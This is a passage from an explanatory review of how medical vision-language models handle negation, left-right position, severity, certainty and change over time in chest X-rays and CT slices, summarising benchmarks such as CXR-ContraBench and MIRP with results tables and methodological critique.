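So CheXzero's two prompts clearly differ in a useful way, but this doesn't prove that it understands "no". Take these invented similarities, with $t=100$:

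| | "consolidation" | "no consolidation" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray with consolidation | 0.40 | 0.37 | 95% |
| X-ray without consolidation | 0.30 | 0.29 | 73% |

The X-ray with consolidation matches "no consolidation" better than the other X-ray does, when it should match it worse. It still gets the higher probability of consolidation, because adding "no" weakens its match slightly more than the other X-ray's. With only these two X-rays, the AUC would be a perfect 1. A cut-off at 50% would diagnose consolidation in both, but one at 85% would separate them. Tiu and colleagues used labelled X-rays to choose a cut-off for each disease, which can correct this kind of error.

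They also warn that results depend on the words in the training reports. If radiologists describe atelectasis without using the term, a prompt containing "atelectasis" may work poorly.

### Bi-MCQ: making the two statements compete

Kim and Lee tested the two prompts separately on three radiology models, CARZero, MedKLIP and KAD. X-rays without the disease should score higher than X-rays with it for the prompt "There is no [disease]". A model that ignored "no" would rank the X-rays identically for both prompts, so its two AUCs would add up to 1. On CheXpert, KAD's AUCs were 0.762 and 0.239, a total of 1.001, and MedKLIP's total was only slightly higher than 1.

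The Bi-MCQ method replaces contrastive training with multiple-choice questions in two directions. The model has to pick the one true statement about an X-ray from options that affirm findings, deny them or do both. It also has to pick the X-ray in the batch that fits a given statement. Each direction has its own cross-attention module, a network that uses the image or text in the question to weight the parts of each option.

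They trained on ChestXray14, another public collection, and tested on several others. The table shows the AUCs on CheXpert before and after training.

| | Positive prompt | Negative prompt | Both compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARZero | 0.923 → 0.896 | 0.491 → 0.896 | 0.903 → 0.898 |
| MedKLIP | 0.781 → 0.770 | 0.275 → 0.762 | 0.574 → 0.768 |
| KAD | 0.762 → 0.771 | 0.239 → 0.752 | 0.590 → 0.762 |

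The negative prompt now works about as well as the positive one. For MedKLIP and KAD, comparing the two prompts used to be much worse than using the positive prompt alone, but no longer is. The change made CARZero slightly worse on positive prompts and no better when the prompts were compared. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, CARZero improved but MedKLIP and KAD stayed near chance.

Kim and Lee also froze both encoders and trained only the matching modules. CARZero's AUC for negative prompts on ChestXray14 still rose from 0.429 to 0.781, compared with 0.836 when they trained everything. About 86% of the gain therefore needed no change to the encoders, so most of the information about "no" that had seemed to be missing was already in them. Kim and Lee conclude, however, that the original encoders aren't sufficient for the finest distinctions. The gain from training only the matching modules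 resembles the colour-binding results, in which a linear map used information that CLIP's ordinary match score didn't use.

### CheXagent and negated prompts

Ordinary contrastive training treats a statement that a finding is absent as a wrong match for every other X-ray in the batch, even those it correctly describes. Bi-MCQ avoids this problem. *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (Ko and Park, 2025) instead uses soft labels, which give partial credit when a statement also fits another X-ray.

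Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025), in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, tried two kinds of contrastive training on a dual-encoder version of CheXagent, changing only the text encoder. The first used the ordinary contrastive loss. The second followed ConCLIP's method and matched each X-ray and its prompt with an opposing X-ray and prompt, so that an X-ray with an effusion appeared alongside one without.

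On 99 prompts, the first method improved the accuracy of the top ten results for negated and mixed prompts by about 10%, and the second by nearly 15%. Both did slightly worse on purely positive prompts, though the second declined less.

This is weak evidence for a general fix. All the prompts concern pleural effusion, and the dataset has only 230 training images and 70 test images. Half of the test images have no effusion, so choosing images at random for "no effusion" would be right 50% of the time. Vu and Sheshappanavar say that the small dataset and single condition raise doubts about whether the gains would generalise.

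### Denying a location or a severity

Radiologists also use negation to rule out only a certain size or location of a finding. "No large pleural effusion" doesn't rule out a small one, and "no consolidation in the right lower lobe" doesn't rule out consolidation in the left lung. A model that only learned to flip a finding from present to absent would misread both phrases as ruling out the finding entirely.

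Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, built a training set of nearly a million image-text pairs that covers more than whether a finding is present or absent. Each false statement in the set changes one fact. For an X-ray with a small left pneumothorax, the false statements include "There is a large left pneumothorax" and "There is no pneumothorax."

Their training method, also called NAST, first looks for the layers of CLIP's text encoder that process negation:

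1. Take a true caption and its opposite, such as "There is no edema" and "There is severe edema".
2. Run the true caption through the encoder, but replace the internal state for one word position at one layer with the state from the opposite caption.
3. Measure how far the match score moves towards that of the opposite caption.
4. During fine-tuning, make larger changes to the layers where this effect is strongest.

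The effect was strongest in the first four layers. However, the captions swap "no" for "severe", so some of the effect may come from how the encoder handles severity.

In the main test, a model picks the true statement from a set of options, typically five to seven. The last column of the table comes from a separate test that rewords denials without "no". For example, "no cardiomegaly" becomes "normal heart size" (cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart). The column shows how many points higher the models score with the reworded options.

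| | Negation test | Affirmative statements only | Advantage of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24.6 | 46.2 | 15.4 |
| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 38.9 | 55.1 | 9.8 |
| CLIP with NegBench's training | 48.7 | 58.9 | 6.3 |
| NAST | 55.6 | 59.8 | 2.8 |

The last column is consistent with word matching. When the options use "no", all four name the same three findings, so a model can't tell them apart by matching names. After rewording, the options use different words, which a model could match.

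NAST did not lower accuracy on affirmative statements, but its lead over the other methods comes largely from its training data. When Abbasi and colleagues trained NegBench's method on the same medical statements, it scored 52.1, compared with 54.3 for NAST, so choosing the layers added only about two points.

They also report a single score for all types of negation, so we can't tell how well NAST handles location or severity. In their examples of these two types, the false statements either give the wrong side or size or deny the finding altogether. Neither kind resembles "no large effusion", which denies only the size.

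### Finding negation in the text alone

If negation in radiology reports were hard to understand, text-only systems would struggle with it too. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this using 6,000 reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan. The systems had to decide whether words such as "fracture" and "pneumothorax" were negated, as about half of them were in the test reports.

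Small language models trained on human labels reached F1 scores of 0.982 to 0.985. An F1 score drops when a model misses denied words or flags words that weren't denied, and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.3 Chat reached 0.974 after seeing only ten examples. It found 98.8% of the denials in ordinary sentences and 97.2% of those in shorthand such as "(–) Metastasis".

Weng and colleagues grouped the hedge "cannot be excluded" with positive findings because it leaves a suspicion open. They grouped "suggest MRI to exclude" with denials if the radiologist had seen no evidence of the condition. The test reports contained only nine keywords in this second group, too few to show how well the systems handle them.

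Bio_ClinicalBERT, one of the small models, scored 0.984. CXR-CLIP's text encoder starts from the same language model, yet CXR-CLIP did badly on "A and no B". Weng and colleagues trained Bio_ClinicalBERT specifically to mark denied words, whereas CXR-CLIP has to compress a query into one vector and compare it with an image. So even a small model can learn the language. Together with Kim and Lee's frozen encoders, this suggests that most of the difficulty lies in how models learn to match text with images. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) tests generative models on the answers they choose instead of their embeddings.

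If an archive has reports, it may be better to label them once with a text system and then filter by those labels. This reliably handles a search for "effusion and no pneumothorax" when the report mentions both findings. Many reports never mention pneumothorax, and for those a person or a model still has to check the image.

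## CXR-ContraBench: medical models that answer "No consolidation" when it is present

A generative model that misuses "no" can make a false statement about a patient. CXR-ContraBench, a benchmark from May 2026, tests for one such mistake. In its main test, each X-ray shows a finding, and one answer option denies it.

### The 235 questions

The main test has 235 questions about 82 studies from CheXpert's validation set. For an X-ray with consolidation, a question in this format could read:

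> Which finding is present in this chest X-ray?
>
> - A. Consolidation
> - B. No consolidation
> - C. Pneumothorax

Every question includes a matched pair like A and B plus at least one other finding, so random guessing would score at most 33%. CXR-ContraBench calls a model's preference for the denial "negated-option attraction".

In the table, "No X" stands for a statement denying the finding that is present. Qwen2.5-VL is a general-purpose model from Alibaba, and LLaVA-Med is a medical version of LLaVA.

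| | Accuracy (%) | Chose "No X" | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 31.49 | 153 | 8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 51.91 | 105 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 30.21 | 153 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 62.55 | 25 | 63 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.60 | 27 | 75 |
| LLaVA-Med | 74.04 | 0 | 61 |
| CheXagent | 37.87 | 7 | 139 |

MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL chose the false denial in 65% of the questions, while LLaVA-Med never did. LLaVA-Med's result is weak evidence that it understands negation, because the denial is always wrong here, as in CREPE's negation test, and a model could avoid these errors by rejecting every denial. LLaVA-Med also got only 27.3% right on 1,000 questions from ReXVQA, an ordinary set of chest X-ray questions, while MedGemma-4B got 82.1%.

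The right answers come from radiologists who examined the images. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) had three radiologists grade each finding as present, uncertain but likely, uncertain but unlikely, or absent. They counted the first two grades as positive and took the majority vote, so a finding can count as present even if the radiologists only thought it likely.

CXR-ContraBench repeated the test with 135,754 questions about 59,173 studies from CheXpert's training set, where software had extracted the labels from the reports. MedGemma-4B scored 33.05% and chose "No X" 84,966 times, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 30.47% and chose it 88,668 times. This rules out an unlucky sample as the cause of the low scores, but any problem with the question format would affect both tests because they share it.

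### Why word matching isn't enough

Affirmation bias, which NegBench found in CLIP models, can't explain why a model would prefer the denial here, because "consolidation" and "no consolidation" both name the finding in the image. A model that only matched words would rarely choose the other finding, and these two options would match equally well. If it picked between them at random, each would get about half of the answers.

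MedGemma-27B comes close to an even split, with 122 right answers and 105 denials. When MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL chose either the right answer or its denial, they chose the denial about two thirds of the time, which is too often to be random guessing between the two.

The developers describe the preference by splitting the score of an option $o$ into two parts:

$$f(o)=u(c)+v(c,\rho)$$

Here $c$ is the finding named in the option, and $\rho$ is the option's polarity, meaning whether it affirms or denies the finding. The term $u$ measures how strongly the image and question support the finding, and $v$ is an extra preference for one wording. In the paper's example, the finding in the image has $u=5.0$, with $v=0.3$ for the affirmative wording and $v=1.2$ for the denial. The other finding has $u=3.0$ and $v=0.8$. The totals are 5.3, 6.2 and 3.8, so the denial scores highest even though $u$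 is higher for the finding in the image.

Any set of scores can be split this way, so the formula doesn't explain where the preference comes from. The measured probabilities are more informative. When the models wrongly chose "No X", its log-probability was higher than that of "X" by an average of 4.79 for MedGemma-4B and 4.12 for Qwen2.5-VL, or factors of about 120 and 60 in probability. Some gap was inevitable because these cases were selected for "No X" scoring higher, but gaps this large don't look like near-ties.

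### Denials in radiology reports

One possible cause is the large number of denials in medical models' training data. The five most frequent reports that *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* lists for MIMIC-CXR's training data all begin with "No". The most frequent, "No acute cardiopulmonary process", occurs 15,829 times.

If this were the main cause, we would expect models to choose "No X" more often for findings that reports often deny. Label counts from *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) allow a rough check. The second column below shows the share of reports that deny a finding, out of those that either affirm or deny it. The last two columns show how often each model chose "No X" in the main test.

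| | Share of denials in reports | MedGemma-4B | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 2% | 11% | 58% |
| Cardiomegaly | 29% | 80% | 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 34% | 82% | 77% |
| Consolidation | 43% | 100% | 42% |
| Edema | 49% | 79% | 73% |
| Pneumothorax | 82% | 100% | 100% |

MedGemma-4B was trained on MIMIC-CXR, and its low rate for atelectasis fits the explanation well, but the rest of the pattern is weak. Reports deny edema much more often than cardiomegaly, yet MedGemma-4B chose the denial about equally often for both. The 100% for pneumothorax is weak evidence, because the percentages imply that only two of the 235 questions were about it. Qwen2.5-VL doesn't follow the pattern well either, since it chose "No atelectasis" more often than "No consolidation".

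MedGemma-4B's 100% for consolidation is based on 31 questions, and radiologists are often unsure about consolidation. In the CheXpert training reports that Irvin and colleagues labelled, uncertain mentions of it were almost twice as common as definite ones.

CXR-ContraBench also rewords the denial while leaving the images and the other options unchanged. The table shows how many times out of 235 each model chose the denial.

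| | MedGemma-4B | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| "No X" | 153 | 153 |
| "Absence of X" | 178 | 140 |
| "X is not present" | 124 | 188 |
| "No evidence of X" | 215 | 168 |
| "Clear of X" | 214 | 132 |

So the effect doesn't depend on the word "no". MedGemma-4B's count is high for "No evidence of X" and almost as high for "Clear of X". The first count fits the idea that the model tends to choose familiar report phrases, but the second fits it less well, because "clear of cardiomegaly" is hardly a stock phrase.

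### The order of the options

A model may also favour an option because of its position. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) tested a medical language model on text-only questions with the options in five orders, and the model gave the same answer in all five for only 23.4% of the questions. *Medmarks* (2026) found that reordering the options affects even frontier models, though it tends to affect smaller models more. For Grok 4 on one small dataset, reordering changed the score more than rerunning the questions in the same order did.

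In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), by contrast, shuffling the answer options changed the average accuracy of two models by less than one percentage point. These results are compatible because a model that always chose A would give a different answer to many questions after a shuffle, but its accuracy would hardly change if the right answers were spread evenly over the positions.

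CXR-ContraBench's software originally put the right finding in a fixed slot. The developers checked the effect on a second test of 507 questions about which finding is *absent*. The expected answer is, for example, "Pneumothorax", and "No pneumothorax" counts as an error. After they shuffled the options, MedGemma-4B's "No X" answers fell from 351 to 256 and its accuracy rose from 24.1% to 46.9%. Qwen2.5-VL's "No X" answers fell from 504 to 420, and its accuracy rose from 0.4% to 16.6%.

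Position therefore accounts for some, but not most, of the errors on the second test. It also can't explain why, on the main test, MedGemma-4B chose "No atelectasis" 11% of the time and "No consolidation" every time. If the model chose answers only by position, its rates for different findings should be similar.

### Removing the denial

For 210 of the 235 questions, the developers made a control version without the denial.

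| | With "No X" (%) | Without it (%) | Times the model had chosen "No X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 30.00 | 56.67 | 139 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 30.00 | 46.19 | 136 |
| MedGemma-27B | 50.95 | 60.95 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 62.38 | 45.71 | 20 |

CXR-ContraBench concludes that the denial is a major cause of error for the first three models. The gains support this, but they are smaller than expected if the models recognised the finding and only got its polarity wrong. In that case, nearly all of MedGemma-4B's 139 denials should have become right answers, raising its accuracy to about 96%, but the number of right answers rose by only 56.

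This suggests that MedGemma-4B often fails to detect the finding. If a model detects nothing abnormal in an X-ray, "No consolidation" may be the only option that fits that reading, even though it doesn't really answer the question. The error would then be a missed diagnosis rather than a misread "no". Missed diagnoses can't fully explain the errors, though, because rewording the denial changed how often MedGemma-4B chose it for the same images. To separate the two causes, the developers could ask the models directly whether each X-ray shows consolidation and compare the answers.

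GPT-4o did worse without the denial. CXR-ContraBench suggests that it may have used the denial to rule out options. For instance, the option "No consolidation" is a clue that the question is probably about consolidation. Removing the denial takes away that clue as well as a tempting wrong answer, and the control can't separate the two effects. If only two options remained, neither GPT-4o nor Qwen2.5-VL did better than the 50% expected from guessing.

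The third option may sometimes name a finding that is also present in the image, which could also lower the scores. CXR-ContraBench's formal definition only requires this option to name a different finding. The test has almost three questions per study, so many of the X-rays probably show several of the six findings. A model that chose another finding that was present would be marked wrong. In the larger test, even checking the labels might not prevent this, because a report can leave out a visible finding. The counts of "No X" answers don't have this problem, since the denial is false whatever else the X-ray shows.

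### Written-out reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, often helps with complicated questions. The CXR-ContraBench prompt had the model decide whether the question was about presence or absence, find the option that names the finding, and then find its negated form. For questions about presence, the prompt also told the model to avoid the negated form, so a model that followed it would never have chosen "No X".

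On the main test, MedGemma-4B still chose "No X" 122 times, down from 153, and its accuracy rose from 31.5% to 43.0%. Qwen2.5-VL improved more, choosing "No X" 57 times, down from 153, and its accuracy rose from 30.2% to 54.5%. But its other wrong answers rose from 11 to 50, so it often replaced "No X" with another wrong answer. LLaVA-Med had no "No X" errors to correct, and its accuracy fell from 74.0% to 68.1%.

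The effect of reasoning varied even more for questions about absent findings. The table gives the number of "No X" answers on the 507 CheXpert questions and on 359 questions from OpenI, another public collection of chest X-rays.

| | CheXpert, direct answer | CheXpert, with reasoning | OpenI, direct answer | OpenI, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 351 | 282 | 79 | 177 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 504 | 368 | 311 | 288 |
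| LLaVA-Med | 42 | 446 | 4 | 218 |

Reasoning made LLaVA-Med far worse on both sets. It helped MedGemma-4B on one set and hurt it on the other. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that medical VLMs often answer questions about images less accurately when they write out their reasoning first. It attributes this to weak perception, because reasoning from an uncertain view of the image can compound the initial mistake.

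These errors are less serious than the ones in the main test. If someone asks which finding is absent, "No pneumothorax" is an odd answer, but it is true and a doctor would draw the right conclusion from it. GPT-4o gave such answers to 470 of the 507 CheXpert questions. Adding an instruction about polarity reduced the number to 135 on CheXpert and from 284 to 1 on OpenI, so GPT-4o had probably misinterpreted what kind of answer the test required. The instruction also helped MedGemma-27B, but it increased MedGemma-4B's errors on CheXpert from 351 to 406.

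Putting three solved examples in the prompt was no more reliable. It hardly changed the results on the main test. On absent findings in CheXpert, it raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 0.4% to 28.4% but lowered MedGemma-4B's from 24.1% to 2.2%. Examples can also strengthen a model's preference for one answer position. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, a model given solved examples chose option A for 76% of the questions, although A was right for 32.2%.

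### A rule that corrects answers without the image

The developers also propose a correction called QCCV-Neg, which changes an answer if all of the following hold:

1. The wording of the question makes clear whether it asks for a present or an absent finding.
2. Exactly one option is a denial.
3. The model chose that option.
4. Exactly one other option names the same finding without denying it.

The rule then replaces the denial with the matching affirmative option. On the main test, this raised MedGemma-4B's accuracy from 31.49% to 96.60% and Qwen2.5-VL's from 30.21% to 95.32%. It corrected all 153 of each model's false denials and did not turn any correct answers into wrong ones.

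These scores are very little evidence of whether the models can read X-rays, because the rule finds the answer from the options without using the image. If one option is "No consolidation" and the question asks what is present, the right answer is "Consolidation". A baseline that never saw the image and always chose the finding that another option denied would probably score close to 100%. When the denial was worded "No evidence of X", the rule replaced 215 of MedGemma-4B's 235 answers, and every replacement was right, so the baseline would score at least 91% on those questions.

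The rule could also do harm outside the benchmark. Suppose an X-ray shows neither consolidation nor pneumothorax, and a model is given the three options in the example above. "No consolidation" would be the only true option, but the rule would change that answer to "Consolidation".

The original version recognised fewer ways of denying a finding. On the main test, it corrected none of the errors worded as "Absence of X", "X is not present", "No evidence of X" or "Clear of X". After the developers added these phrases to its list, it corrected all of these errors too, but it could still miss denials that use phrases not on the list.

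The rule also worked less well when the options didn't always form a matching pair. On 396 OpenI questions about present findings, MedGemma-4B gave 279 wrong answers, 270 of which denied the finding. The rule could correct only 197 of those denials, because the other 73 didn't have exactly one matching affirmative option.

After the developers fine-tuned MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL on 4,000 questions in the benchmark's format, drawn from different studies, both models scored 100% on present and absent findings. The developers acknowledge that the models may have learned only to avoid options beginning with "No" when asked what is present. The same habit would explain why LLaVA-Med made no "No X" errors.

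A better test would include questions for which the denial is correct, and its options wouldn't reveal which finding matters. Abbasi and colleagues built such a negation test. Its options all name the same findings, and two radiologists reviewed the questions. But it was designed for dual encoders, so it doesn't show how MedGemma or GPT-4o would perform.

### From multiple choice to written reports

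ReXVQA gives some idea of how often this error occurs in questions not written to provoke it. On 30,000 of them, MedGemma-4B scored 80.36% overall but only 42.18% on those with an explicit negation. Only 51 of its answers met the rule's conditions, and changing them raised its accuracy on the negation questions by two percentage points. Choosing the matching denial therefore explains very little of MedGemma-4B's poor accuracy on these questions.

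A written report has no list of options, so a model that misses a consolidation may write "no consolidation", leave the finding out or describe the shadow in other words. The developers say their analysis doesn't cover free-text reports or implicit negation such as "the lungs are clear". To measure false denials in reports, someone could have a model write reports for the same X-rays and compare each denial with the radiologists' labels. Weng and colleagues found that text systems are already good at detecting denials in reports, so much of this could be automated.

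There appear to be no published CXR-ContraBench results for MedGemma 1.5, GPT-5 or later flagship models. The closest evidence is Yoon and colleagues' test of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 on negated questions. Those questions had no list of options, so we can't tell from them whether the newer models would still choose "No consolidation" on CXR-ContraBench.

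## Left and right, severity, certainty and change in medical images

A report can be right that a finding is present and still get its details wrong. For example, "small left pleural effusion" is misleading if the fluid is on the right or if there is a lot of it. Researchers have tested models on side (laterality) far more thoroughly than on severity or certainty.

### Why side is difficult

Radiologists view a chest X-ray as if they were facing the patient, so the patient's left is on the right of the picture. CT slices, which are cross-sections of the body, have the same left-right orientation. In an ordinary photo caption, "the dog on the left" usually means the left of the picture. A model that learned "left" and "right" from photo captions therefore has to swap them when it reads a scan.

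*MedGround* (2026) used a VLM to check whether descriptions of chest X-rays matched marked regions of the image. The VLM rejected some correct descriptions that mentioned a side. Reminding it of the viewing convention raised the share it accepted from 88.95% to 97.22%. But a checker that accepted everything would score 100% on that measure, so the gain doesn't show how well the VLM catches a wrong side.

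A model can often answer a question about which side an organ is on without using the scan, because the liver is on the right in nearly everyone and the spleen is on the left. But an effusion can be on either side, so a model could do well on questions about organs and still put findings on the wrong side.

Everyday photos contain fewer such clues, because a horse can stand on either side of a cart. CLIP performed at chance on left and right in ARO, and *What's left can't be right* (2023) found no sign that larger CLIP models did better.

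Newer generative models do use position in everyday photos. They attach a code to each image patch that records where it was in the picture. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) shifted these codes by half the grid, so that patches on the left carried codes from the right. This flipped 77.6% to 84.0% of the left-right answers that had matched the objects' real positions. The tests covered Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, and used photo sets including the spatial test What'sUp. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answered "left" to 71.0% of the questions, although "left" was correct for only 47.8%, and this bias explains part of its flips.

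### Relative positions in CT slices

*Your other Left!* (Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether generative models can identify the relative positions of organs. Its benchmark, MIRP, uses 4,878 abdominal CT slices, each with a question about whether one organ is above, below, left or right of another, such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?"

They built it as follows:

1. Segmentation software outlined up to 117 kinds of organs, bones, muscles and vessels in each scan.
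2. For each slice, they randomly picked two structures that appeared only once and were at least 50 pixels apart.
3. They compared the centres of the two structures to find the right answer.
4. They randomly rotated and flipped the slices, so that the usual anatomy would no longer predict the answer.

Wolf and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Pixtral-12B, Llama 3.2 (11B) and JanusPro-7B, and ran each experiment three times. In the prompt, they explained what kind of scan it was and told the model to answer from the image rather than from knowledge of anatomy. All four models scored about 50%, which is the chance level because "yes" and "no" are equally common answers.

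They then marked the two structures with letters, numbers or a red and a blue dot, and mentioned the markers in the question, as in "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?" Even with each model's best marker type, scores ranged from only 50.6% to 59.7%.

Removing the organ names from the question helped much more. When the question was "Is the letter A below the letter B?", GPT-4o scored over 85%, and Pixtral scored over 75% with dots as markers. The marked scans still showed the same organs, so these two models could locate the markers but used their positions poorly when the question named the organs. JanusPro and Llama 3.2 improved less. They also had trouble with markers on a blank white background, which suggests a general weakness in judging positions, largely unrelated to medicine.

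### Separating seeing from knowing

Flipping and rotating the slices makes it possible to tell whether a model answers from the image or from textbook anatomy. Take the question "Is the liver to the right of the stomach?" The liver is normally on the patient's right, so the textbook answer is always yes, but the answer by position in the image depends on how the slice is turned:

| Slice | Liver appears on the | Answer by image | Textbook answer |
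|---|---|---|---|
| Standard view | left | no | yes |
| Mirrored left to right | right | yes | yes |
| Rotated by 180° | right | yes | yes |
| Mirrored and rotated by 180° | left | no | yes |

A model that always gave the textbook answer would be right in two of these four cases. Its overall score would be 50%, the same as guessing, although it was following a consistent rule. Wolf and colleagues therefore scored the answers to the left-right questions a second time, against the usual anatomy:

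| | Correct by image (%) | Correct by usual anatomy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 75.7 |
| Pixtral | 50.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| JanusPro | 49.0 | 49.3 |

GPT-4o's answers agreed with textbook anatomy three quarters of the time. The evidence for Pixtral is weaker, and Wolf and colleagues don't claim the effect for the other two models.

GPT-4o might instead have understood "right" as the patient's right, as a radiologist would. Reading a rotated slice carefully in this sense also gives the textbook answer. Mirrored slices help separate careful reading from recitation. In a mirrored slice, the liver appears on the patient's left, as in people with situs inversus, a rare condition in which the organs are reversed. A careful reader would therefore answer no, which disagrees with both the position in the image and the textbook. But when answers were marked by image position,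 GPT-4o and Pixtral scored above chance on both mirrored and rotated slices, which fits recitation better than careful reading.

The models scored at chance in the other orientations, including the standard view. If they had only been reciting anatomy, they should have scored below chance there. The breakdown seems to include questions about above and below, which can't be clearly answered from anatomy, and this may have hidden the drop.

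### Objections to the benchmark

One reviewer for MICCAI, the conference that published the paper, pointed out that the source cited for the models' strong anatomical knowledge had excluded all questions with images. The paper also doesn't test whether the models can recognise the organs. A model that can't find the stomach in a CT slice would have to guess or rely on anatomical knowledge, however well it understands "left". Wolf and colleagues replied that they had tested this early on and found results consistent with their main findings, but they left the test out of the paper. The reviewer still recommended rejection.

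This objection also affects how to interpret the marker results. Questions with only letters require no knowledge of organs, so GPT-4o's success on them can't show whether it recognises organs but answers from textbook anatomy instead of the image, or doesn't recognise them at all. When a question gave both names and letters, GPT-4o could have ignored the names and compared the letters. Its poor score on those questions shows that naming the organs interfered with the comparison.

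Another reviewer asked whether the models failed because the slices were turned in unfamiliar ways. Wolf and colleagues answered that results were also poor in the standard view. They accepted that they hadn't linked these errors to mistakes in any clinical task.

### Leaving the comparison to a geometric rule

*Your other Left!* tested four general-purpose models. *A Modular Agent for Reliable and Auditable Spatial Relation Verification* (Abel, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2026) included a medical model, MedGemma-4B, which scored 51.8% on 938 questions from MIRP. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 51.6% on the same questions.

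MedGemma's F1 score was 67.2. A model that answered yes to every question on a balanced test would have an accuracy of 50% and an F1 score of 66.7, so MedGemma probably answered yes to almost every question. It doesn't seem to have relied on memorized anatomy, since that would have produced many more "no" answers.

Abel and colleagues then built a system in which the VLM no longer judges the positions:

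1. A parser, with the VLM as a backup, turns the question into two organs and a relation, such as (liver, left of, spleen).
2. A separate detector, trained on 61 anatomical classes, finds both organs in the slice.
3. A fixed rule compares the centres of the detected organs and answers yes or no.

| | Alone | With the detector and rule |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 51.8 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.6 | 94.1 |

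Of the better version's 55 errors, 28 came from the detector placing an organ inaccurately, 12 from it missing an organ, and 15 from the system misreading the question. Errors can be traced this way in such a system, which is a practical advantage over a VLM that only outputs an answer.

The gain is large but narrow. The rule closely matches how MIRP defines the right answer, so the main remaining difficulty is finding the organs. The detector was also trained on scans from the same collections, although Abel and colleagues excluded the test patients. It finds normal organs, but a system for reports would also have to find effusions and tumours. Such a system would then have to convert a position in the image to the patient's side, because the rule goes by the image, where the liver appears left of the spleen in the standard view.

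There appear to be no published MIRP scores for the flagship models of 2026. *Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) introduced a newer and much larger benchmark, with 12,027 questions in a category called "spatial concept". These questions don't cleanly test whether a model can tell left from right, because software replaced one term in each correct caption with a random term from the same category, so "left" could become "right", "linear" or "ovoid shape". Many of the wrong captions make no medical sense, so a model might reject them without seeing the image.

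### Severity

A controlled test of severity would show a model an X-ray with a small effusion and have it choose between "small pleural effusion" and "large pleural effusion". The test would also need X-rays with large effusions, because otherwise a model could score 100% by always choosing "small". No published test appears to score severity separately. NAST combines severity errors with other errors in a single score.

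The closest evidence concerns a model's written reasoning. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) changed one detail, such as a side or a size, in the reasoning of two medical VLMs and measured how often the final answer followed the change. It either gave the edited reasoning back to the model in a new prompt or placed it at the start of the model's own answer for the model to continue. The table gives the percentages for both models.

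| Detail changed | In a new prompt | As the start of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Present or absent | 42.4 and 71.9 | 86.0 and 74.3 |
| Size | 17.5 and 44.8 | 72.5 and 63.5 |
| Side | 3.4 and 26.3 | 17.2 and 47.4 |

For severity, LLaVA-Med's rate rose from 12.5% to 66.7%. So the models can use words for size and severity, at least when they appear in what looks like the models' own reasoning. The experiment doesn't show whether the models can tell a small effusion from a large one in an image.

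Of these details, side influenced both models' answers the least, even in the second condition. *Position, Not Provenance* suggests that the problem may lie in how the models represent side. The comparison favors presence, because changes to it bear directly on a yes-or-no answer. Some of the results rest on fewer than 25 cases.

### Certainty

There also appears to be no published test in which a model must choose between "possible pneumonia" and "definite pneumonia" for the same X-ray. Part of the difficulty is deciding which answer is right, because the shadow is the same whichever word a radiologist uses, and two radiologists may disagree. CheXpert's radiologist grades, which include "uncertain but likely", could be a starting point.

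The wording of hedges also varies. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract hedges from chest X-ray reports and found 42 phrases that each occurred more than ten times. The model sometimes extracted words about severity or when a finding began, so it didn't always separate certainty from other details, even with text alone.

Counts of hedges in generated reports provide indirect evidence of how models handle uncertainty. *UR²-MLLM* (2026) compared reports from versions of a report-writing model with the radiologists' reports. A version trained without one of the method's rewards used "could" nearly twice as often as the radiologists did, and "possibly" and "might" almost four times as often. The full version used these words less often but still overused the most common hedges. A model could match the radiologists' overall rate while hedging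 about the wrong findings, so these counts can't show whether it expresses uncertainty where it should.

### Change over time

Change is easier to test because researchers can reverse the order of two X-rays. If an effusion grew between Monday and Friday, showing Friday's image first should change the correct description from "worsened" to "improved". Both orders use the same two images, so a model can't get both right just by recognising an effusion.

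The standard dataset is MS-CXR-T, which *Learning to Exploit Temporal Structure for Biomedical Vision-Language Processing* (2023) introduced together with BioViL-T, a model that takes an earlier X-ray as well as the current one. It has 1,326 image pairs with the labels improving, stable or worsening for five findings. The usual measure is macro-accuracy, which gives each label equal weight, so a model that always says "stable" gets 33.3%. These are the results that *CoCa-CXR* (2025) reports, in percent:

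| | Consolidation | Effusion | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax | Edema | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioViL | 56.0 | 63.0 | 60.2 | 42.5 | 67.5 | 57.8 |
| BioViL-T | 61.1 | 67.0 | 61.9 | 42.6 | 68.5 | 60.2 |
| CoCa-CXR | 69.6 | 68.1 | 56.4 | 59.3 | 71.8 | 65.0 |

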